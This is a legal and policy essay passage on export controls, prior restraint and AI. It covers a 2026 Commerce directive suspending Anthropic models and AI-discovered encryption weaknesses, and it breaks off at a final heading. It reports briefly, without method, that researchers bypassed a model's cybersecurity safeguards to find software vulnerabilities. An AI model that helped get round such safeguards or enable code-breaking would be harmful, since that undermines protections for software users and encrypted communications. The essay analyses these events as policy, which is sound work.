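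The Fifth Circuit refused Wilson a preliminary injunction in 2016. The majority thought that the possible, irreversible harm to national security from releasing the files outweighed the temporary harm to his rights, and it did not decide whether he was likely to win. Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the State Department was imposing a prior restraint on domestic speech without clear authority. The majority's approach helps the government in any case about hazardous information, because a judge who expects irreversible harm can keep the information offline for years without deciding whether the restriction is constitutional.

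In 2018 the State Department settled with Wilson and agreed to let him publish the files. Several states sued, and a judge in Seattle blocked the release. In 2020 the government transferred control of the files to the Commerce Department, which led to the special EAR rule on firearm files posted online. The states challenged the transfer too. No court in this dispute decided whether the First Amendment protects the files from export licensing.

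### How little courts review export decisions

The Ninth Circuit ended the states' challenge in 2021 on a different ground, that Congress had largely barred courts from hearing such cases. The Arms Export Control Act prohibits judicial review of decisions to designate items as defense articles, and the court held that this also covers decisions to remove items. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export control work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. An exporter who thinks a licence refusal is unreasonable therefore has few options beyond appealing within the department.

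In the 1990s, the State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the source code printed in the book. Karn argued that the distinction was irrational. In 1996, a federal judge in Washington held that he could not review the decision to put the disk on the Munitions List, and rejected Karn's First Amendment claim. An appeals court sent the case back after control of encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department.

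These limits usually do not block constitutional claims, because the Supreme Court will not read a law as barring them unless Congress says so very clearly. Courts could therefore hear Bernstein's and Junger's cases. But judges who hear such claims often defer to officials about the danger, particularly if the evidence is secret. A lawsuit over a June 2026 export directive on AI models raises some of the same difficulties.

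Criminal defendants have more protection than companies seeking licences. In *United States v. Zhen Zhou Wu* (2013), the First Circuit overturned two Munitions List convictions because the trial judge had told jurors to accept the State Department's later determination that the parts were on the list, when the jury had to decide that itself. But a jury's decision comes too late for a researcher who wants to know before she publishes whether her work is controlled.

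The lack of judicial review can also hurt the government, because *Freedman* requires a licensing scheme for speech to provide prompt access to a court. The more firmly Congress excludes judges, the harder it is to defend the scheme when it applies to a scientific paper.

### Whether AI output is speech, and whose

All these cases involved human authors. If an AI model writes the dangerous explanation, a court would have to decide whether anyone has a First Amendment right to share it. The main candidates are the developer, the user and the reader.

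Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to give rights to the model itself. Corporations have speech rights, but the Supreme Court justified this partly by reasoning that they are associations of people. Mark and Scher find the user's claim stronger, since a person who uses a model to write an essay intends to communicate, even if the wording surprises her. The claim weakens as models act more independently. For example, a user who asks an agent to "find something interesting" and leaves it running overnight has expressed little about the weapon design it produces.

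The reader's claim does not depend on who wrote the text. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign governments that sent it may have had no First Amendment rights. By the same reasoning, Americans could have a right to read a chatbot's answers. But *Lamont* concerned writing by people, and nobody has a right to receive information just because it is useful. Critics such as the law professor Peter Salib argue that AI outputs are not protected speech.

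Courts have only begun to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled on the question in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. She was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle.

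Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not its weights, which nobody can read. They compare weights to object code. *Bernstein* involved only source code, so the Ninth Circuit panel expressed no opinion on object code, although Mark and Scher say the panel declined to protect it. The comparison is still reasonable, but a company could answer that researchers publish weights so that others can study them.

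For many hazardous discoveries, a court might not need to decide whether a model's output is itself protected speech. If a company's scientists read a model's result, check it and write a paper, the paper is their speech even if a machine had the idea. Newspapers have the same protection when they print documents that somebody else wrote. The question is harder when a chatbot sends the result to a customer before anyone at the company has seen it.

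## AI models and their answers under export law

An AI company in California with foreign customers and foreign engineers might export three things: a model's weights, which let the recipient run the model independently; access for a customer in another country to a model kept on the company's servers; and answers to that customer that contain controlled information. Officials wrote most of the export rules before any of this was possible. The rules fit weights fairly well but are poorly suited to access, though the Commerce Department used them to restrict access in June 2026.

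### Model weights

Copying a model's weights from the United States to a server in another country is an export in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls weights "the actual technology item itself". Giving them to a foreign engineer in California is therefore probably a deemed export. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the Commerce Control List, which had no entry for weights until January 2025.

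That month, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly concerned advanced chips. It also created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private (Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*). The entry covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, a level that few if any models had then reached. Companies needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with an exception for firms based in the United States and certain allied countries.

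The rule did not control weights that anyone could download. These weights already counted as published under section 734.7 of the EAR, and Commerce judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being. The rule also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign government would gain little by obtaining them. It would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time anyone, including a Chinese company, published a stronger open one. A developer could have needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in India but not to post them publicly.

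Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the interim final rule, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule, effective 19 November 2026.

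Entry 4E091, the control on model weights, was still in the regulations in June 2026, although Commerce had promised not to enforce it. Enforcing it would not have helped the department much that month, because the weights stay on the developer's servers when customers use a model over the internet. A control on weights therefore mainly affects the developer's own foreign staff. Now that the entry is gone, unpublished weights probably fall under EAR99 unless they match another entry, and a company can send them to most countries without a licence.

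### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, to help them find and repair weaknesses in software. Three days later, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the company an is-informed letter.

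Commerce uses these letters to tell a named company that it needs a licence for particular exports. They take effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers connected with China. Lutnick's letter was much broader. Anthropic would need a licence to send either model to any other country, or to provide it to a foreign person anywhere, including in the United States, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

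The directive left Americans free to use both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone that evening (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026)). The UK's AI Security Institute, which was evaluating the models, lost access too.

Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets Commerce require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the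 second power, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Neither power easily fits a worldwide ban. A risk involving Chinese military intelligence does not obviously explain why a Canadian programmer should need a licence. Commerce could answer that a Chinese agency might use an account opened in Canada, and that Anthropic could not tell who was behind each account. That concern is reasonable, but it would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online service.

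Under the emerging technology power, section 4817 requires Commerce to follow an interagency and public notice process before it identifies a technology for control. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had done so (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the is-informed letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said such letters do not necessarily follow the process used for licences (S&P Global (2026)). That may be right for section 744.22, but it does not explain how Commerce could skip the steps in section 4817.

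### The government's and Anthropic's accounts

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused. Kessler told Congress that Commerce had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

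Anthropic called the bypass narrow and said it revealed nothing that other public models could not find. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledged that Fable 5 had in one case written code demonstrating an attack, but reported that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

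The two sides may have been applying different tests. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two reasons to control a model. The first is that it adds to what adversaries can already do, and the second is that it has a dangerous capability at all. Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence under the first test but nearly irrelevant under the second. The first test avoids burdening American companies for little benefit. The case for the second is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

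Commerce did not apply the second test consistently, however. The test would have covered most frontier models, but Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Some commentators suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export directive. But the government negotiated almost daily and lifted the controls in under three weeks, which it had little reason to do if punishment was the main aim.

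### The terms of release

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners.

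Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to find and fix security problems, work on standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. Anthropic's own, longer list of commitments included early access for officials to powerful new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless programming requests more often.

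Before the directive, such cooperation was only voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had told agencies to set up a framework for developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how officials could make the next company take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Whether or not the directive was lawful, it gave the government bargaining power, because Anthropic could not afford to leave its best models offline while a court decided.

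### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case management software for lawyers. It relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it sued in a federal court in Washington to have the directive set aside, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)).

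Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bars the president from using it to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. The first argument was probably stronger, since Lutnick had not based the directive on the emergency powers. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the usual law for challenging agencies, so Legion would have had to persuade the judge that courts can still stop an agency from acting with no authority at all.

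Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, reported on 31 July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government gave permission before a court could rule on whether anyone needed it, as with Fouchier's licence in the Netherlands.

### Whether access is a release

Suppose a Canadian programmer in Vancouver sends a prompt to Fable 5, which runs on a server in Virginia and sends back text. If the model is the controlled item, it is hard to say that anyone has exported it, because it has stayed on the server. If she moves to Boston on a work visa, the question becomes whether Anthropic has released technology or source code to her. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so using the model does not reveal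 how it works.

Commerce's earlier positions support this view. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of computers and software as a service, not an export. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), summarises the resulting position as allowing a company to host software in the United States and let foreigners use it, provided they could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Commerce's 2016 view that potential access is not a release supports the same conclusion.

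The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. The new model can acquire much of the original's ability even though its developer never sees the original's weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Commerce could argue that giving users access to a model amounts to giving them the technology if they can extract what makes it valuable.

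Harvard Law Review responds by comparing a model's answers to object code. Commerce doesn't treat giving a foreign colleague object code in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the source code. The comparison is less helpful for the programmer in Vancouver, because sending object code abroad is an export, but she receives neither the weights nor any code. Distillation also takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so it is a better argument for limiting bulk use than for banning every foreign user.

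The Commerce Department could also rely on the Export Control Reform Act, which defines "export" by what the term "includes". That wording suggests that other transactions might qualify. However, the Act's examples all involve an item leaving the country or someone releasing technology or source code. The department's regulations use the same categories, and an agency normally has to follow its regulations until it changes them.

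Treasury Department sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, so the government might argue that export controls can too. But those sanctions rest on the emergency powers act, which covers a wide range of dealings with foreigners, not just exports.

Even if access were an export, Commerce would have to explain what kind of item a model is. If the model is technology, it must be information for making or using something else, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify what. Commerce could call the model software instead, but the deemed export rule covers only source code and technology, and users don't receive source code or technology when they use a running model.

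Anthropic would also have had weak arguments. The Harvard Law Review suggests that the company might have relied on section 734.7 because the public had such wide access to Fable 5. But that section excludes from export controls software that the public can obtain, and Anthropic's customers could obtain only the model's answers.

Under the present regulations, the argument that access is not a release is considerably stronger. For some cases, Commerce has a more suitable rule in Section 744.6, which restricts Americans' support for military intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries, even when those Americans export nothing. The department could use it to stop a company from serving a Chinese intelligence agency, but not to stop it from serving a programmer in Vancouver.

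### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving Commerce clearer authority. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let the department control remote access to items covered by the Export Control Reform Act if their use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips they could not lawfully buy.

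The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee. On 25 June, during the Anthropic dispute, the advocacy group FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. There is no sign that the Senate had done so by early December.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that Commerce does not already have this authority. That is a fair reading of what the House believed, but judges give limited weight to bills that have not become law, since members may vote for one merely to remove doubt. The bill covers remote access to controlled items, so Commerce would still need a valid control on the AI model itself.

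In November 2026 Commerce restricted some remote access without the Act. The rule that formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Russia, Macau and certain other places. The controlled export is still the shipment or transfer of the chips, so the rule does not apply to Anthropic merely because a foreign customer sends questions to a model on a server in Virginia.

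Mayer Brown suggests that if Commerce wants to control models again, Commerce could define the abilities that concern it and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Other developers would then know whether the control covered their models. Publishing the definition would not resolve whether using a model is an export.

### When an answer is technology

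Rozenshtein suggests instead that a chatbot's answers can themselves be technology if they contain "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item. This theory avoids the difficulty about release, because a user who reads an answer has plainly received its contents. It is also consistent with Commerce's older position on hosted software, which never allowed a company to send its users controlled technology.

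Export controls can cover some AI answers, but fewer than the word "necessary" in the regulatory definition of "technology" suggests. Most entries on the Commerce Control List control only technology "required" for a listed item. An explanation of how metals melt would not qualify, but a working set of furnace settings for a controlled turbine blade might.

Whether export law controls a model's answer about cybersecurity, a subject that worried officials in June, depends on the details. The list controls technology for developing "intrusion software", which broadly means programs designed to get past a computer's defences and take data or change how other programs run. But the entry for this technology exempts information that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. If a foreign engineer asks a model to find the flaws in her company's program so she can repair them,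 much of the answer could fall outside the control, though a finished attack tool would be harder to exempt.

The theory also does little to justify the June directive. Lutnick imposed a licence requirement on the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone make. Harvard Law Review adds that an answer nobody has asked for yet is only potential technology, and Commerce's view is that potential access is not a release. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop controlled answers from reaching foreigners, which was the point the two sides disagreed about.

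### A foreign student in Boston

Arjun Rao, an Indian citizen, is studying engineering in Boston on a student visa. He asks a chatbot how to cast a single-crystal turbine blade for an airliner engine so that it meets the strength threshold in entry 9E003. The chatbot, which runs on a company's servers in Virginia, gives him working settings like those on a manufacturer's process sheet. An American manufacturer would need a licence to give him those settings, because it would need one to send them to India.

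The company that runs the chatbot is the most likely exporter, because its server sends the answer and a written exchange of technology with a foreign person is a release. The model is not a legal person, and the user does not export anything by reading the answer. If one company built the chatbot using another company's model, the Commerce Department could plausibly pursue either, because the regulations don't divide responsibility between them.

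The company would argue that nobody on its staff chose to reveal the settings or even knew them. This is a good defence to a criminal charge, which requires a wilful violation, unless someone had warned the company that its chatbot was giving out controlled processes. It is a weaker defence to a civil penalty, because Commerce does not generally have to prove knowledge. The department considers fault when it sets penalties, though, and it is not known to have penalised anyone for a chatbot's answer.

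The company might also argue that Rao created the technology himself and used its model only as a tool, as he might use a simulation program to work out the settings. That would be fairly convincing if he had supplied his own measurements and spent weeks testing ideas with the model, but not if he had asked one question and received a recipe.

If Rao downloads a model with published weights and runs it on his own computer, he may get the same answer without anyone exporting it. The EAR excludes the weights, and nobody else has sent him the settings. He would become an exporter if he emailed the settings to a friend in Mumbai. An American classmate could lawfully get the answer from the company's chatbot, but she would be the exporter if she then showed it to Rao.

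Public sources can change the result. What matters is whether the settings themselves are published, not whether the model learned from public documents.

| Source of the settings | Likely position under the EAR |
| --- | --- |
| One published paper | Excluded |
| Several published papers, combined without adding anything | Probably excluded |
| Published papers, plus new settings the model worked out | New settings controlled |
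| A manufacturer's confidential process sheet | Controlled |

The second row is less certain than the first. In the Stagg dispute, the State Department argued that combining public data can create new technical data, and the government made a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. The EAR have no such rule, and published facts remain published when someone collects them. But if the papers give a range of temperatures and the model identifies the one that works, that choice is unpublished and may be the most valuable part of the answer.

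Neither Rao nor the company can easily tell which row applies. A model usually cannot reliably trace a statement to the documents it learned from, and a search that finds no matching paper doesn't prove that none exists. They also may not know whether the settings work. If the settings would produce a cracked blade, they are probably not "required" for a controlled blade, but someone might have to cast a blade to find out. Similarly, a developer may not know whether a model's answers on nuclear topics contain Restricted Data.

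Suppose the model worked out the settings and they appear nowhere else. They probably don't count as published, though the company could argue that they do because anyone can subscribe to the chatbot and ask the same question, just as anyone can pay to read a journal. Journal subscribers all get the same existing text, whereas the model produced the settings only when Rao asked, and the next person might get different ones or a refusal.

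The fundamental research exclusion is more promising if Rao is working on an open university project and plans to publish, but it covers only the project's results, not controlled inputs. Rao's university would call the model's answer a result of its project, while Commerce could call it an input from the chatbot company. The university would have the better argument if Rao had used the model to analyse his own experiments. If he had only asked for the recipe, the answer would look more like an input, such as a process sheet from a sponsor.

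If no research project is involved, an unpublished answer that contains controlled settings is probably subject to the EAR. Commerce does not require a licence to publish technology of this kind, so the company could still send the settings to Rao without a licence if it first posted them on a public website, but every engine maker would then have access to them.

The State Department's rules, the ITAR, would be stricter for a fighter engine. The chatbot company could not use the ITAR's research exclusion because it is not a university. Published settings would not be technical data. However, a long conversation in which a chatbot guided Rao through designing a fighter engine blade might count as a defense service, although officials wrote that rule with human engineers in mind.

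A company that wanted to avoid all risk would have to verify every user's nationality or refuse such questions from everyone. Checking nationality would be costly and intrusive for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so the company would more likely refuse. American engineers would then lose access to answers the law allows them to have, much as they lost access to Fable 5 in June.

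## The encryption weaknesses that AI found in 2026

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at both Anthropic and OpenAI found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, which warned the public on 2 December without explaining what the weaknesses were. No agency has announced that it classified the findings, but the companies have not published them.

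### What happened, by date

Much of the story comes from reporters' unnamed sources. The table separates their accounts from what agencies and companies have confirmed.

| Date | On the record | Press reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer | | AI companies hold private talks with the Trump administration about encryption |
| October | | Anthropic puts its AI cryptography research on hold |
| November | | Google brings its own to a near standstill |
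| 30 November | Anthropic publishes research on lattice cryptography | |
| 2 December | US agencies disclose that AI companies have found weaknesses | |
| 3 December | NIST, the civilian standards agency, tells organisations to upgrade faster | |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they found the weaknesses | |
| 6 December | | Officials asked companies to pause such research, and the NSA is considering restrictions |
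| 8 December | The NSA denies that it is slowing AI | |

The government's two announcements of 2 December differed in tone. In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA said that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned. In a separate release, the NSA told operators of the government's classified and military networks to replace older encryption faster. There it called the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, "a significant threat", according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the advice that night.

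The two messages are compatible, because a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still be urgent if the repair takes years. But the public found them confusing. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets by 5 December, when the government and the two AI companies coordinated statements to calm the public.

### What the companies disclosed

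When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser and the bank's server set up a secret key over a connection that anyone might be watching. They can do this safely because some calculations are easy to perform but extremely hard to reverse. The RSA cipher relies on multiplication. A computer can multiply two huge prime numbers in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the result. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a similar one-way calculation with points on a curve. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut for reversing the calculation. Engineers can't fix it as they would a programming error, so they have to switch to a different method.

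Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies wrote that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected systems and said they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines". They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption.

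Outsiders tried to work out the rest, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected the clues. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a private briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptography software, inferred from the methods the NSA flagged in its guidance that the companies may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was broken. Neither the government nor the two companies have confirmed any of this.

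Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. To them, a cipher is broken once someone finds an attack that takes noticeably less work than the designers intended. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, so a computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. Suppose an AI model found a method that took 2¹¹⁰ steps. Cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the same computer would still need about 41 million years. The real improvement, if there is one, could be much larger or smaller than this.

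*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a more worrying account than the official statements. It reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

### Why post-quantum encryption is the remedy

Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large quantum computer could reverse the calculations behind both RSA and elliptic curves. NIST adopted its post-quantum standards for that reason. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the new standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses that the AI models found. An organisation can therefore address both threats by switching to the new standards, which it probably already planned to do.

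The main difference is the timetable. Cyber officials in the United States and elsewhere had wanted to finish the change by 2031, but Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to move their systems in the first half of 2027, and the critical ones sooner. NIST has promised earlier dates for retiring the old methods.

The NSA believes adversaries are already recording encrypted messages to read later. A new encryption method protects only what people send after they adopt it, so delay leaves more messages at risk. Basu and Sabin (2026) explained in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that the change is slow because many organisations do not know which algorithms they use, and some will have to replace physical equipment.

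Nobody has proved that the replacement is secure, either. The research that Anthropic published on 30 November concerned lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that underlie the main post-quantum standards. Shortly before the paper came out, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that an AI model had found a way for a quantum computer to solve certain structured lattice problems much faster than anyone expected, although the method was still far too slow to use. He had once asked specialists why they didn't choose less structured lattices, which need longer keys but give an attacker less structure to exploit, and never got an answer that fully satisfied him.

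Other experts were less concerned. The MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wrote that the attack would need "computational resources of astronomical proportions" and did not improve the known attacks that use ordinary computers. NIST assessed the research and remained confident in its standards. The case for switching to the new methods is therefore that their problem is so far only theoretical, while the problem with the old methods is known.

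### The reported pause

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the Trump administration had asked the AI companies to pause their work on encryption. At least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had agreed.

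Reuters went further the same day, reporting that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request (Constantin, 2026, *NSA AI cryptography curbs*). It cited two people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that Anthropic had been on hold since October. If so, either Anthropic did its lattice research before then or the pause did not cover it.

On 8 December, the NSA rejected the suggestion that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial does not settle that question, because an agency could ask for a pause on one subject and still truthfully deny that it was slowing AI in general.

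### The restrictions under consideration

Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering three restrictions and had shared its proposals with the companies:

- Staff might need security clearances to do sensitive cryptography work at AI companies.
- Companies might have to limit how far their customers can use AI to look for flaws in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA might get a first look at any significant code-breaking result.

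The clearance requirement would probably be the most disruptive. Ordinarily, only US citizens can get clearances, so the requirement would exclude many researchers at AI companies, including permanent residents, whom export law treats like citizens. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

Limits on customers would instead affect people such as a professor who wants to test a new cipher before recommending it. The professor would use the same prompts as someone trying to break the cipher, so a filter could not easily tell them apart. The companies are already adding such safeguards, so a formal rule might change less than it appears to.

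A right to see results first would resemble the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s, except that the agency would deal with a few companies instead of a whole academic field. It would also be easier to carry out, because the companies have been reporting their findings anyway.

Reuters could not find out whether the proposals would become formal rules, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. No official has publicly cited a statute for either the pause or the proposals. The pause may not need one, since a company can choose to stop its own research. Compulsory rules would need a legal basis, and any that blocked publication would be subject to the constitutional limits on prior restraint.

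It is unclear how voluntary the pause was, since the companies had seen what happened to Anthropic's best models in June. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private parties but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. A company would have to sue to rely on that case, and no AI company has publicly complained of coercion over encryption.

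### What separated the published results from the withheld ones

The same companies also published many mathematical results that autumn. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*, OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October on the recommendation of an advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that computers need exponentially growing time to solve a basic kind of logic puzzle. Many results in theoretical computer science had assumed it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, which they could do only because the refutations were public.

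On 23 November both companies published proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different. Aaronson (2026) explained in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists had long considered this problem a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous open question in their field.

None of these results gave anyone a practical way to read other people's messages. Basu and Sabin noted that, as of 28 November, no one had publicly shown that AI could break any widely used modern encryption. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis overturned an assumption about how much harder problems become as they grow, but an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly can still be useless at the sizes that matter in practice.

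The companies withheld only some of their code-breaking findings. Anthropic published the lattice research and, earlier, other cryptographic weaknesses that researchers had found with Claude. The companies seem to have decided what to withhold based on whether a result weakened encryption that people currently depend on and could not quickly replace. This is an inference from a small number of cases, because neither company has announced a rule and nobody outside the companies can compare the withheld findings with the published ones.

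Such a line would be difficult to apply consistently. Aaronson pointed out that the lattice method is impractical partly because of large constants in its running time, and that researchers often improve constants. Anthropic's decision to publish let hostile governments start on those improvements, but it also let the designers of the new standards find out how much safety margin the standards have. The balance of benefit and harm is worse for encryption already in use, because an attacker can use an improvement at once while defenders need years to respond.

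Anthropic showed the lattice paper to a number of cryptographers before releasing it. To prove that they had seen it, some of those who knew about the paper posted a cryptographic hash of its title, a string of characters meant to reveal nothing about the original words. A security researcher discovered the title by having AI models guess plausible ones until one matched the hash. A new independent group of 21 cryptographers has offered to review code-breaking research and advise on disclosure, according to Raw Story's *Very significant* (2026).

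### Neither open nor classified

NSDD-189 did not apply to the encryption findings, because the companies appear to have paid for this work themselves.

The government also had no obvious power to classify what private companies had found on their own. The NSA could classify its own analysis of the companies' reports, and may have done so without announcing it. A contract between the government and either company could also contain undisclosed secrecy terms.

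The companies instead settled the matter through what they called "close consultation on what to disclose and when". This in effect created the kind of grey area the Corson panel described in 1982, but without the panel's time limit on review or its regular count of restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published a deadline for releasing their methods, and the government has not disclosed how many findings it has asked companies to withhold.

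Consultation had some advantages over classification. The companies kept control of their findings, so they could warn the public and prepare their own systems. They could also brief firms such as Cloudflare, which has to do much of the repair. That would have been harder if everyone at Cloudflare who heard the briefing had first needed a clearance.

Export law may complicate this sharing, as it would for the chemist who withholds her method for making a toxic chemical. The Commerce Control List covers technology for systems that defeat encryption, so Anthropic or OpenAI might need a licence to explain a method to a cryptographer in Paris, unless an exception applies.

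### What cryptographers think of the secrecy

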